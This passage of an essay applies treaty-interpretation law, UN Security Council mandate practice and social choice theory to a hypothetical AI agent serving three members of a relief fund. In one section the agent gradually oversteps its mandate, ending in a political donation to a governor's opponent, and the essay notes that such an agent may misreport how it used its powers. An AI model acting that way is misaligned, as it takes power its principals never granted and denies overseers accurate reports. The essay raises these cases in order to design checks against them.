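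Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed as a judge for the case, accepted in her *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* that negative votes stop a resolution from being evidence of the parties' agreement. Christopher Greenwood put more emphasis on how resolutions can be used, writing in his *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* that the resolutions of a body in which all the parties sit are part of their subsequent practice and so can aid interpretation. Japan still lost the case, because the Court found that the programme's design and implementation were not reasonable in relation to its research objectives.

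In the strike case, the ILO's supervisory committees had held for decades that the convention protects strikes, and a significant majority of the states that had joined it agreed. Some openly disagreed, and the International Court of Justice held that, because of their opposition, it could not find that practice had established the parties' agreement.

So if two members of the relief fund later announce what "vulnerable" means, they do not bind the third. Otherwise, after signing, they could vote through terms that the third would have refused to sign. A majority could decide the meaning if the mandate itself allowed it. The whaling convention, for example, lets three-quarters of the votes cast change its detailed catch rules, although a government can still opt out by objecting.

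A majority's view can still count as evidence. Because some states objected, the Court refused to treat the majority's view as the parties' agreement, but it used that view as supplementary evidence to confirm a conclusion it had reached on other grounds. It also gave "great weight" to the committees' view, and it ruled against the objecting states.

Courts have occasionally gone further. The European Convention on Human Rights originally allowed the death penalty. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and that states had consistently observed a moratorium. The court considered this strong evidence that they had amended the convention. This case is easier than one in which a party openly acts on the opposite reading, as the relief fund's bank might, because states observed the moratorium consistently.

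### Other rules, special meanings, drafting records and languages

Article 31 also requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. In the strike case, the International Court of Justice looked at two UN human rights treaties of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. Nearly all the states in the labour convention had also joined these treaties, and the few others had not objected. The Court inferred from this a common understanding that the labour convention protects strikes too.

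This is hard to reconcile with what the Court had just decided under the previous paragraph of Article 31. Four states had opposed this reading in the proceedings, and the Court had treated opposition of this kind as enough to defeat a finding of agreed practice. Yet it now counted the same four as part of a common understanding, on the ground that none of them had clearly rejected the right to strike when it joined the treaty that protects it.

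Under the last paragraph of Article 31, an interpreter gives a word a technical or unusual meaning only if there is proof that the parties intended it. One party's habit of using the word that way is not enough.

Article 32 deals with supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the preparatory work, which is the record of how the parties drafted the text. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Drafting records are often incomplete, and much of what they contain is what individual negotiators wanted before they reached agreement.

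The four objecting states in the strike case were Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland. According to CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy institute, all four argued that the preparatory work showed the drafters had left strikes out deliberately. The Court found the record inconclusive. Before the 1948 conference, the ILO's office had asked governments whether the text should leave open the question of strikes by *public officials*. Most that answered said yes, and very few mentioned strikes in general.

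Article 33 covers treaties with official texts in several languages. Each text has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the interpreter presumes that the terms have the same meaning in all of them. If applying Articles 31 and 32 does not remove a difference in meaning, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose. If Security Council Resolution 242 had been a treaty, neither camp could simply have relied on the language version it preferred.

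### The relief fund, article by article

We can see what the rules can do by adding a preamble and drafting minutes to the fund example. The mandate's preamble reads, "Recognising that floods, disease and poverty all cost lives in the region, and wishing to help first those least able to recover by their own means". In the only relevant exchange in the minutes, the bank proposed to define the most vulnerable as households below the national poverty line, but withdrew the proposal after the other two members objected. Nobody offered another definition.

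The first year added four events:

- In February all three members signed a letter in which they defined "the region" as the whole river basin.
- In April all three approved the evacuation of a flood plain, and recorded that they were doing so only because of the emergency.
- In June the AI asked each member whether seasonal farm workers were "people in the region", and said it would start helping them in August unless someone objected. The bank and the health organisation agreed. The disaster agency's delegate sat through the meeting on the question without commenting, and the agency did not react to the payments that followed.
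- In October the disaster agency and the health organisation voted, against the bank, that anyone who lives in a flood zone or has a chronic illness is among the most vulnerable, whatever their income.

The ordinary meaning of the words doesn't rule out any member's group, since poverty, flood risk and illness can each make a person easy to harm. But "most" requires a comparison, so if two-fifths of the population live in flood zones, they can't all be among the most vulnerable just because they live there. "People" also excludes businesses, so the fund might house a shopkeeper by the river but could not replace his stock.

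The preamble removes more. It names three dangers, so no member can maintain that its own is the only one that matters, and all three readings fall in the form in which the members first held them. It also puts first the people least able to recover by their own means, which counts against rebuilding the shopkeeper's house, since he has savings. (It doesn't count against evacuating him, because savings are no help to someone who has drowned.)

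The bank will reply that "means" refers to money, so the preamble supports its position. The whaling judgment gives some reason for caution about that argument. The preamble mentions disease as well as poverty, and a bedridden pensioner with modest savings may be less able to recover than a poor but healthy farmhand.

The February letter is a subsequent agreement, so it rules out reading "the region" as the province. The April approval was a practical arrangement and doesn't change the meaning of "vulnerable". The disaster agency's silence in June probably counts as acceptance, because the AI had asked it a direct question and given it time to answer.

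The October vote does not establish an agreement, because the bank opposed it. The AI can treat the vote as supplementary evidence of how two members understand the text, but the evidence is weak. A rule that admits everyone in a flood zone gives the word "most" no effect, and "whatever their income" fits badly with a preamble about people's own means.

The AI can't add its own payments to this record as practice. Under the 2018 conclusions, only the parties' conduct counts as practice, although other conduct may help an interpreter assess it. The AI also shouldn't rely on the rule that an international organisation's practice can contribute to the interpretation of its founding treaty, though someone might compare it to such an organisation. If its payments became precedents, it could gradually rewrite its own mandate.

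Economists and disaster planners each have technical senses of "vulnerable", but neither the bank nor the disaster agency can prove that all three members meant to use one of them. The members have signed no other relevant instrument, and the mandate exists in only one language. The only remaining source is the minutes, which confirm that the members did not adopt the poverty line as their definition. The minutes don't show that the poor are outside the mandate, or that the members preferred to define vulnerability by flood risk or illness, since nobody proposed either.

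So far, the AI has worked out that it may help anyone in the river basin who is in danger from poverty, floods or illness, including seasonal workers, and that it should begin with those least able to recover. It still has no way to compare the destitute family on the dry hillside with the bedridden pensioner, or to divide the disputed money among the three kinds of need. Articles 31 to 33 contain no tie-breaker, such as a rule to choose the narrowest reading when in doubt.

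The judges in the strike case stopped at a similar point, finding that the convention protects the right to strike but determining nothing about its "precise content, scope or conditions". They also refused to consider a question about the committees' powers that the ILO had removed from its request, because doing so would have replaced the ILO's judgment with the Court's.

### An agent in the place of a judge

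The judges who interpret a treaty in court don't answer to the parties. They hear each side argue, and others carry out their ruling. The relief fund's AI, by contrast, works for the members, who can jointly dismiss it, and it spends money based on its own reading of the mandate. It may also hear far more from whichever member has the largest staff.

These differences matter, but judges have never been the only people who interpret treaties. In their commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), Dörr and Schmalenbach point out that nobody can apply a rule without some understanding of what it covers. Government ministries routinely interpret treaties, and they are not independent of the parties either.

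The amount of discretion interpreters have is a more serious problem. They must place "appropriate emphasis" on each element, and the 2018 conclusions list clarity, specificity and repetition only as examples of what gives practice weight. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, quotes Lord McNair, who thought that writers on treaties approached no part of the subject "with more trepidation" than interpretation. In the strike case, fourteen judges had the same file and split ten to four. Two copies of an AI could follow every article and still disagree about whether the disaster agency's silence was acceptance. Researchers have only begun to test how consistently models apply such rules.

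The rules were also made for states that owe each other obligations, whereas the fund's mandate gives an agent a job. The founding treaties of international organisations are a near equivalent, since they grant powers as well as impose duties, and Articles 31 and 32 apply to them too. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, considers agents that would carry out a state's instructions unless an action breached a designated treaty. It discusses whether they could use the Vienna rules as they stand or would need special rules of interpretation and an arbitral body. Such an agent can often refuse when in doubt, but refusing is not a safe course for the relief fund's AI, because its text is an instruction to act.

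Even so, an AI that followed these rules would do better than one that weighed everything it had read, because the rules limit what can determine the mandate's meaning. The bank's strategy paper, the October vote and a phone call from the health organisation's director can't determine it, so members have less to gain from lobbying the AI after they have signed. The three members can still settle the meaning together at any time by signing a letter.

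The rules also require the AI to give reasons that the members can check. If the disaster agency complains that the fund refused to rebuild the shopkeeper's house, the AI can point to the words in the preamble about people's own means. The agency may answer, perhaps rightly, that the AI gave those words too much weight, but it knows which step to contest and which words to ask the other members to change.

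## How United Nations mandates are read by those who carry them out

The relief fund's mandate resembles a UN Security Council resolution more than a treaty. States that sign a treaty mostly carry it out themselves, whereas the Council often agrees on a few loose sentences and gives the work to an administrator, a general, a group of willing governments or some other agent. These agents can seldom ask a court what their orders mean, so they usually have to start without a ruling.

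### Why a resolution is not a treaty

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) compared the two kinds of text in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010). Kosovo was a province of Serbia that the UN had administered since 1999 under Security Council Resolution 1244. Its leaders declared independence in February 2008, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. The answer depended partly on whether Resolution 1244 forbade it.

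In paragraph 94 of its opinion, the Court held that the Vienna Convention's rules "may provide guidance" but that an interpreter must also consider other factors. A treaty binds the states that join it, whereas a Security Council resolution can bind every UN member even though only fifteen governments vote on it. The final text of a resolution represents the view of the Council as a body. An interpreter may therefore need to look at what Council members said when they adopted the text, the Council's other resolutions on the subject, and what UN bodies and the affected states did afterwards.

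The last item is looser than the treaty rule, which gives practice special authority only if it establishes that the parties agree. "UN bodies" can include the mission carrying out the resolution, so an agent's own conduct may become evidence of what its orders mean.

Michael Wood, a British government lawyer, had reached similar conclusions in a 1998 article and kept the same general approach when he revisited the subject in 2017. The Swedish international lawyer Per Ahlin sets out much of Wood's reasoning in *From Libya to Syria*. Resolutions are often drafted by "non-lawyers, in haste, under considerable political pressure", and the drafters want a unanimous vote more than a tidy text. The circumstances in which the Council adopted a resolution may therefore matter more than they would for a treaty, and fine points of wording may matter less. Wood advises readers to learn the political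 background, what the Council had already done about the problem, and how it drafts resolutions.

Two resolutions on Libya show that similar wording can grant different powers. In February 2011, the UN Security Council told states in Resolution 1970 to take "all the necessary measures" to keep weapons out of the country. Nobody read this as permission to use force, because the Council had invoked Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. Less than three weeks later, the Council used almost the same phrase in Resolution 1973 to authorise an air war.

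A drawback of Wood's approach is that the governments that were in the room can claim to know what everyone meant, because much of the negotiating takes place in private. Ahlin accepts that this leaves them better placed than others to influence the interpretation. The German lawyer Jochen Frowein preferred to ask how a neutral observer would understand the text, and in practice gave the members' subjective intentions little weight.

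Public statements made at the time of the vote are a reasonable middle course. They are better evidence than a memo that appears a year later, because the other members hear them and nobody knows yet which reading will be useful. Still, delegates speak for the record, and a speech that no one answers is only one member's reading.

### How the Court read Resolution 1244

Some governments argued that Kosovo could not declare independence on its own because Resolution 1244 had set up an interim administration "pending a political settlement". The Court noted that in a resolution on Cyprus, nineteen days after Resolution 1244, the Council had specified that any settlement must preserve a single sovereign state, but it had set no such condition for Kosovo. The Council had also addressed demands to the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name in earlier resolutions, whereas Resolution 1244 mostly addressed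 states and UN officials. The Court found the language "at best ambiguous" and would not read a prohibition into it. It advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had broken no rule of international law.

An agent would be wrong to take this as a licence to do whatever its mandate leaves unclear. The Court held that the people who declared independence had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people, outside the system that Resolution 1244 created, so they needed only the absence of a prohibition. The relief fund's AI has no powers apart from its mandate, so it needs authorization to act, and a sentence too ambiguous to forbid something may also be too ambiguous to authorize it.

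Judge Leonid Skotnikov voted against answering the question at all. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, he maintained that "everything hinges on the interpretation" of Resolution 1244. In an earlier case on Namibia, he noted, the Council itself had asked for the opinion, whereas here the General Assembly was asking what the Council's orders meant. The majority thought it could answer anyway, but Skotnikov had a point about who is entitled to ask for an interpretation. If a newspaper hired an eminent lawyer to define "vulnerable", the AI could learn from her opinion, but she would have no authority to settle the matter for the three members.

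### What the Council authorised in Libya

In early 2011 an uprising began against Muammar Qadhafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969. By mid-March his forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) includes the full text.

Security Council Resolution 1973 authorised states "to take all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack in Libya, but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". It also banned flights over the country and allowed states to enforce the ban. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

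Several governments noticed how much the text left open. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had answered questions about who would enforce the measures and within what limits. India's ambassador said it was not certain who would enforce them. Brazil feared that force might do "more harm than good" to the people it was supposed to protect. South Africa voted in favour but, as Ahlin recounts, said it did not support "unlimited military intervention under the pretext of protecting civilians".

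NATO took command of the military operations on 31 March, according to its *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011), and ended them on 31 October. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) lists over 26,500 sorties, including more than 9,700 strike sorties. Rebels took the capital in August and killed Qadhafi in October. By then the coalition had spent seven months bombing one side of a civil war, and governments were arguing over whether the Council had authorised that.

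### Whether the coalition exceeded its mandate

The critics first point to the rest of the resolution. The Council first demanded a ceasefire. It also supported a dialogue that would lead to political reforms, and reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty and territorial integrity. This looks more like a plan to stop a war than to win one. In the debate, members who voted in favour also stressed that the sole objective was to protect civilians, and Colombia called the purpose essentially humanitarian.

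The Council also did not limit protection to civilians whom the government threatened. People in towns loyal to Qadhafi were civilians too, and air strikes that helped the rebels advance brought the fighting to them.

The most damaging evidence comes from inside the coalition. In the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*, Lord Richards, who headed the British armed forces during the war, said that at some point regime change "became the accepted means" of keeping civilians safe in the long term. He called it an "ineluctable change of mission", but if the mission changed, someone other than the Council changed it.

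In 2016 a House of Commons committee concluded that a limited intervention in Libya had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change", as Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign* reported. The British government disputed the committee's account of the basis for the intervention. According to Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the committee's chair accepted that a wish to protect civilians had initially driven the policy.

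Ahlin makes the best case for the coalition. The resolution allowed whatever was *necessary* to protect civilians, and the government was the main threat to them. The coalition could not stop the government's forces without fighting them, and if NATO had left after saving Benghazi, Qadhafi might have taken revenge over the following weeks, months or years. The legal scholar Mehrdad Payandeh argues that the fall of the government could be a legitimate consequence of measures the coalition took to protect people, but not a legitimate goal in itself.

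Ahlin adds that nobody should have been surprised. The Council had already referred Libya to the International Criminal Court in Resolution 1970. When the Council adopted Resolution 1973, Britain spoke of a future "free from the tyranny" of Qadhafi's regime, and Germany said he must give up power immediately. No state said then that regime change was not allowed. China, South Africa and others raised that objection in May, during a debate where, by Ahlin's count, more states supported the operation than opposed it.

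Some of these points are weaker than others. Germany wanted Qadhafi to go, but it abstained because it would not support the use of force, so its remark hardly shows that the Council authorised force to remove him. Ahlin concedes that such statements referred to a peaceful transition. He also concedes that the coalition's supporters in May spoke in general terms, while the critics said exactly what they thought the mandate ruled out. The silence in March proves little either, since Russia had asked about the limits and complained that it got no answer.

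The argument from necessity is much harder to dismiss. It clearly covers a strike on tanks outside Benghazi, and probably one on the headquarters that sent them. But as the months passed, the justification depended less on an attack in progress and more on a forecast of what Qadhafi would do if he survived. The forecast may well have been right, but the coalition made it, judged it and acted on it, and the Council never voted on the wider aim.

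The coalition was stricter about ground troops. NATO's *We answered the call* presents the absence of "boots on the ground" as compliance with the mandate. Ahlin doubts that the mandate required this, because occupation legally means effective control of territory, and soldiers can be present without controlling any. Richards mentioned that Britain had a few people in the rear with the rebels. The coalition therefore mostly kept to a limit that the mandate may not have contained, but interpreted the mandate's purpose broadly, which mattered much more.

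### Libya and the later votes on Syria

In October 2011, as civil war was developing in Syria, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the conflict and said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Ahlin quotes Russia's ambassador complaining that in Libya a demand for a ceasefire had become a "full-fledged civil war" and that the no-fly zone had "morphed" into the bombing of oil refineries and television stations. Russia was still citing Libya in 2016 and 2018.

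Russia had its own reasons for protecting the Syrian government, and Libya was a convenient argument. In 2017 Russia vetoed two drafts on chemical weapons that had no connection with Resolution 1973. South Africa's vote is better evidence that Libya affected decisions on Syria. It had voted for the Libya resolution, but it abstained on Syria in October 2011 because it suspected a "hidden agenda" of regime change. Sarah Brockmeier, Oliver Stuenkel and Marcos Tourinho, whose study Ahlin cites, concluded that the Libya controversy contributed to the deadlock over Syria but was not its primary cause.

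That seems a fair reading, and even a contributing cause can do serious harm. An agent that reads its mandate broadly may finish its current job but leave its principals unwilling to agree on the next one. If the AI had used the relief fund's loosely worded mandate to run a poverty programme, the disaster agency would be slow to sign another like it.

### From a mandate to orders

UN peacekeepers also work under loose mandates, but they have more written guidance between the mandate and the decision to use force. According to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, a mission's concept of operations and rules of engagement typically influence its behaviour more than the language of its mandate does.

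Suppose the Security Council tells a mission to protect civilians under threat of violence. Planners turn this into a concept of operations, which describes the tasks, where the troops will go and in what order. The rules of engagement then state when soldiers may use force, for what purpose and on whose authority. Commanders write orders that comply with both documents. By the time the mandate reaches a lieutenant at a roadblock, somebody has decided whether he may fire at armed men who are walking towards a village but have not attacked it, a question the Council probably never discussed.

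These documents leave the ambiguity in place but move the decision to planners, who have to commit to an interpretation on paper before anyone acts, while their superiors can still easily object. Resolution 1973 used this approach only in part. It required a concept of operations from the states that enforced the no-fly zone, but it asked states only to inform the UN Secretary-General immediately of the measures they took to protect civilians, which was the part people later argued about.

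The first UN team in Kosovo arrived before the details of its mandate were settled. *How to read UN Security Council resolutions* (Shalev, 2015) prints the recollections of Martin Griffiths, a member of that team. The team did not know which powers it had and which remained with the federal government in Belgrade, including whether it could control the border with Macedonia or tax goods that crossed it. The war had destroyed the telephone lines, so the mission depended on a mobile network. Belgrade controlled the network's licence and occasionally switched the network off as a reminder. The UN could not ask Belgrade to hand over the licence, because that would have implied that Belgrade still had authority in Kosovo.

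Griffiths and his colleagues often asked the UN's lawyers in New York for advice and got nothing of practical use. He recalls that the resolution was vague to avoid a Russian veto, and "we would have to live with that". The vague wording had ended an argument, and a more precise ruling would have revived it.

The UN mission in Kosovo largely decided for itself how much authority its mandate gave it. The Secretary-General gave the Security Council a preliminary plan two days after the Council adopted Resolution 1244. Six weeks later, his representative in Kosovo issued a regulation that vested "all legislative and executive authority" in the mission, and backdated it to the day of the resolution. In 2010, the International Court of Justice read the resolution and the regulation together and concluded that they had replaced the existing Serbian legal order.

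An agent wrote a broad account of its own powers in Kosovo, and a decade later that account was part of the law. This was hardly a seizure of power, because somebody had to govern Kosovo and the Security Council had seen the plan.

### Reports, silence and renewal

Agents report to the Council so that its members can object, but a routine report is a poor source of legal interpretation. In March 2008 the Secretary-General told the Council that "the Assembly of Kosovo", a body under UN supervision, had adopted the declaration of independence. If so, the declaration would have come from an institution bound by the UN's rules. The ICJ gave the phrase little weight because the report was meant to inform the Council of events, not to analyse them legally.

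The Court paid more attention to the silence of the Secretary-General's representative after the declaration in 2008. He could annul acts of the Assembly that exceeded its powers. He had a duty to intervene in such cases and had objected to several acts between 2002 and 2005. The judges therefore inferred from his silence that he did not regard the declaration as an act of the Assembly.

An expiry date is a stronger check than a report because it forces the Council to decide whether the mission continues. Most peacekeeping mandates run for a fixed period, often a year or less, and renewal requires nine votes and no veto. Council members read the mission's reports before they vote, and they can rewrite the mandate if they dislike how the mission has interpreted it. The people running the mission know this when they interpret the mandate.

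The Council did the reverse in Kosovo, where it set up the mission for an initial twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Under this clause, members who want to end the mandate need nine votes and no veto. In 2010 the ICJ found that Resolution 1244 was still in force, more than a decade after that first year.

In Resolution 1973 the Council gave its panel of sanctions experts an initial term of one year but set no end date for the use of force. The governments that objected in May 2011 therefore needed a new resolution to end the authorisation, and Britain, France and the United States could each veto one. The Council ended the authorisation in October, days after Qadhafi's death, when the coalition no longer needed it.

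Expiry dates can also do harm. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension for the UN force that was helping to keep Macedonia out of the Yugoslav wars, a few weeks after Macedonia established relations with Taiwan. A member with a veto can use a renewal to pursue an unrelated dispute, and an agent that fears this may start to serve that member rather than the group. Renewal is also weaker evidence of approval than it looks. Members may dislike what a mission is doing but renew it because they expect worse if it leaves.

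Still, having no date is usually worse, and it is common across the UN. The Secretary-General's 2025 review of how the organisation carries out its mandates found that most active mandates had no provision for review or termination, and that Security Council resolutions had become about three times as long as they were thirty years earlier.

Members can also rule out a reading before an agent adopts it. Security Council Report describes how, in resolutions on Iran and North Korea from 2006 onwards, the Council cited the Charter articles that don't permit force. Russia and China insisted on this clarity in some of these cases. This works for readings that a member can foresee, but it would not have helped much in Libya, where everyone knew force would be used and the argument was about how far it could go.

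### A contested mandate for Gaza

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 on Gaza by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution authorised an International Stabilization Force and welcomed a Board of Peace as a transitional administration. The force may use "all necessary measures" to carry out its tasks, which include "ensuring the process of demilitarizing the Gaza Strip".

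That phrase can be read as two different orders. In one reading, soldiers must take weapons from Hamas, the armed group that had governed Gaza, if it refuses to give them up. In the other, they provide security for a disarmament that somebody else has negotiated. The word "ensuring" suggests the first reading, but "process" allows the second. Hamas rejected the resolution and argued that a force assigned to disarm it would not be neutral. Pakistan had voted for the text, but later that month its foreign minister said that Pakistani troops would not go to Gaza to disarm Hamas.

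A government that contributes soldiers can therefore enforce its own reading by keeping them at home or restricting what they may do. The relief fund's members could similarly withhold their contributions, and the AI would end up following the reading of whichever member still paid.

The Council did set some limits. It authorised the Board and the force until 31 December 2027 and asked the Board for a written report every six months. Members will have to vote to continue the operation after that date, which they did not have to do in Libya. But the force's command must be acceptable to the Board, so the Board reports on an operation over which it has considerable influence. The Board's role is also supposed to last until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily" completed a reform programme, and the resolution does not name anyone to judge whether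 it has. The Board may therefore have to decide whether its own job is finished, and it would be tempted to prolong it.

### An agent that reads its own powers

The relief fund's AI could stretch its mandate as the coalition in Libya did, without acting dishonestly at any step. It might first evacuate a flood plain. The residents would otherwise return to dangerous houses, so it funds rebuilding them on higher ground. The province does not allow building there, so the AI lobbies for a new planning law. The governor refuses, so it donates to his opponent's campaign. Each step is arguably needed for the previous one to succeed, and each protects vulnerable people.

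Asking whether a measure is necessary for the goal won't stop this, because the answer is yes each time. The AI can instead watch for the kind of change Richards described. When its reason for acting shifts from a present danger to a prediction of what somebody will do later, or when it starts to act on the people in charge rather than help the people at risk, it should treat the next step as a new mission and ask the members to authorize it. The serious objection to this rule is that they may refuse, as Russia very likely would have in Libya, and civilians might have died as a result. But a likely refusal is a reason to think the members have not granted the power, so it can't also be a reason not to ask.

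The AI should write its own concept of operations before it spends anything on the disputed groups. The plan would state whom it will help first, how much it may spend on each kind of need, and which measures it considers outside the mandate. The AI should ask the members to approve the plan jointly. Permission to spend disputed money could lapse after a year unless all three members renew it. Help for people who qualify under every member's reading should continue even if that permission lapses, since otherwise any one member could threaten a clinic's funding to win concessions at renewal.

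This approach does reasonably well on speed and openness to correction. It is less predictable, because "circumstances" is a vague word and two copies of the AI could weigh the same speeches differently. Its even-handedness depends on which circumstances the AI considers. If the AI considers private conversations held during the drafting, it will favour the member that had the most people there.

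The AI should not copy the UN's practice of counting an agent's own conduct as evidence of what its mandate means. The mission in Kosovo shows how an agent's early choices can become law, and an AI that makes thousands of payments a week would set precedents much faster.

The members also need information from someone other than the AI. An AI that has misread its powers may misreport how it used them without meaning to, because it will leave out whatever it thinks the mandate plainly allowed. An auditor who answers to all three members and can inspect the accounts without going through the AI would have noticed the donation to the governor's opponent.

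## Combining the members' readings by voting or bargaining

The treaty rules narrowed the relief fund's mandate, but they gave the AI no way to divide the disputed 70 million dollars among the members' groups. The AI could ask each member to judge the options, then combine their answers with an aggregation rule, a fixed method that turns separate rankings, scores or judgments into one decision. Elections use such rules, and so do companies that train AI models on many people's opinions. Economists and philosophers study what these rules can and can't do in a field called social choice theory.

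### Five rules and three different winners

Suppose the AI can spend the disputed money in poor districts (P), spend it in flood districts (F), or split it equally between them (S). Each member scores the options from 0 to 10, and all three members give a 2 to leaving the money unspent. The health organisation slightly prefers P because the poor districts have the fewest doctors.

| | P | S | F |
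|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Disaster agency | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Health organisation | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Majority rule compares the options in pairs. P beats both of the others by two votes to one, because the bank and the health organisation rank it first. P also wins under the Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last.

Both rules use only the order of the scores. If the AI adds up the scores instead, F wins by one point. If it picks the option whose lowest score is highest, so that the least satisfied member does as well as possible, S wins.

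The last rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The AI works out how much each member gains over its fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal, and multiplies the gains. Each member's fallback here is 2. P drops out because the disaster agency would rather leave the money unspent. S gives gains of 3, 3 and 4, with a product of 36. F gives gains of 1, 8 and 3, with a product of 24.

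| Rule | P | S | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (pairwise wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 | P |
| Sum of scores | 17 | 16 | 18 | F |
| Lowest score | 0 | 5 | 3 | S |
| Nash product | excluded | 36 | 24 | S |

Any of the three options can win depending on the rule, so an AI that picks the rule also picks the result. Current models tend to do this without mentioning it. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models 1,200 problems in which two people had to choose one of five options together. In each problem, the option with the highest total score was different from the option with the highest minimum score. When the request didn't mention how to combine the scores, the models still recommended one option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases.

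The models also differed in which rule they used. On invented scores, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest sum 95.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 43.9 per cent. On real film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6 per cent. In a separate test, repeating an identical question changed the answer in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. When the users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked them to choose. So the relief fund's members can get a predictable result from an AI, but only if they name the rule.

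### Whether one member's 10 equals another's

F won the sum only because the AI treated a 10 from the disaster agency as equal to a 10 from the bank. Suppose it instead rescales each member's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The bank's scores for P, S and F become 1, 0.29 and 0. The agency's become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the health organisation's become 1, 0.5 and 0. The sums are now 2 for P, 1.29 for S and 1 for F, so P wins even though no member's views have changed.

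This rescaling gives each member the same range, but it also makes the health organisation's mild preference for P over F (7 against 5) count as much as the agency's strong preference for F over P (10 against 0). Another reasonable method is to make each member's scores add up to the same total, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes in part of its analysis. Then F wins again, and P and S tie for second place.

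Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem Shepsle used to argue against legislative intent, thought that no such adjustment could be right. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). That may be too strong for institutions that have something measurable to compare. If the members agreed to score each option by expected deaths prevented, their numbers would be comparable, but they would first have to agree that preventing deaths is the mandate's purpose.

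The Nash product avoids the problem of scale. If the agency multiplied all its scores by ten, including the 2 for spending nothing, both products would rise tenfold and S would still beat F. According to *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), Nash proved in 1950 that only his solution satisfies four conditions. The result must not depend on the parties' scales, must treat identical parties alike, must leave no way to make everyone better off, and must stay the same if an option nobody would have chosen is removed.

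Critics of this last condition have proposed alternatives such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which measures each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain. In the relief fund, S gives the bank and the agency three-eighths of their largest possible gains and the health organisation four-fifths. F gives the bank only an eighth, so S wins by this standard too.

The Nash product doesn't depend on scale, but it can give a risk-averse party a smaller share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with two parties who divide a pie. One values its share at face value, and the other, which is risk-averse, values its share at the square root. The Nash product gives the risk-averse party only a third of the pie, because a small slice already gives it most of the satisfaction it would get from the whole.

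The result also depends heavily on the fallback. If the agency claimed that unspent money was worth 4 to it, the product for S would fall to 12 and the product for F to 18, so F would win. Members would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they value the fallback.

Nash's theory also assumes that the range of outcomes is convex, meaning that the parties can reach any average of two outcomes. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers typically assume convexity to guarantee a single solution. The fund's three options don't meet this condition, but allowing lotteries between them would. A coin toss between P and F is worth 6.5 to the bank, 5 to the agency and 6 to the health organisation, if their scores also reflect their attitudes to risk. No member likes this less than the split, and the bank likes it more.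 Few institutions would stake 70 million dollars on a coin toss, but the calculation suggests that the members rate the split poorly. The AI could usefully ask whether they would prefer to alternate, funding poor districts one year and flood districts the next.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn several people's rankings into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his conditions in their modern form:

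- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including ones with ties.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No one person's strict preferences always become the group's.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five conditions.

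Majority rule fails the second one, as the circle of cash, flood defences and clinics showed. The Borda rule fails the last. Suppose the agency came to prefer the split to F, but still ranked P last. Nobody has changed their view of P against S, yet S gains a point and draws level with P. Someone could use the same weakness to rig the result by adding options. If they add two slightly worse versions of the split to the original rankings, and all three members place them just below S, the Borda rule gives S nine points and P only eight. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this weakness matters for AI. Developers often train models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would. A model can also easily produce many near-copies of one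 answer.

Lupia and McCubbins's objection applies here, since a method that fails for some rankings may work for others. On the scores above, majority rule ranks P over S and S over F with no circle, because the options lie on a line from all-poor to all-flood and each member likes an option less the further it is from that member's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and majority rule never produces a circle when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line.

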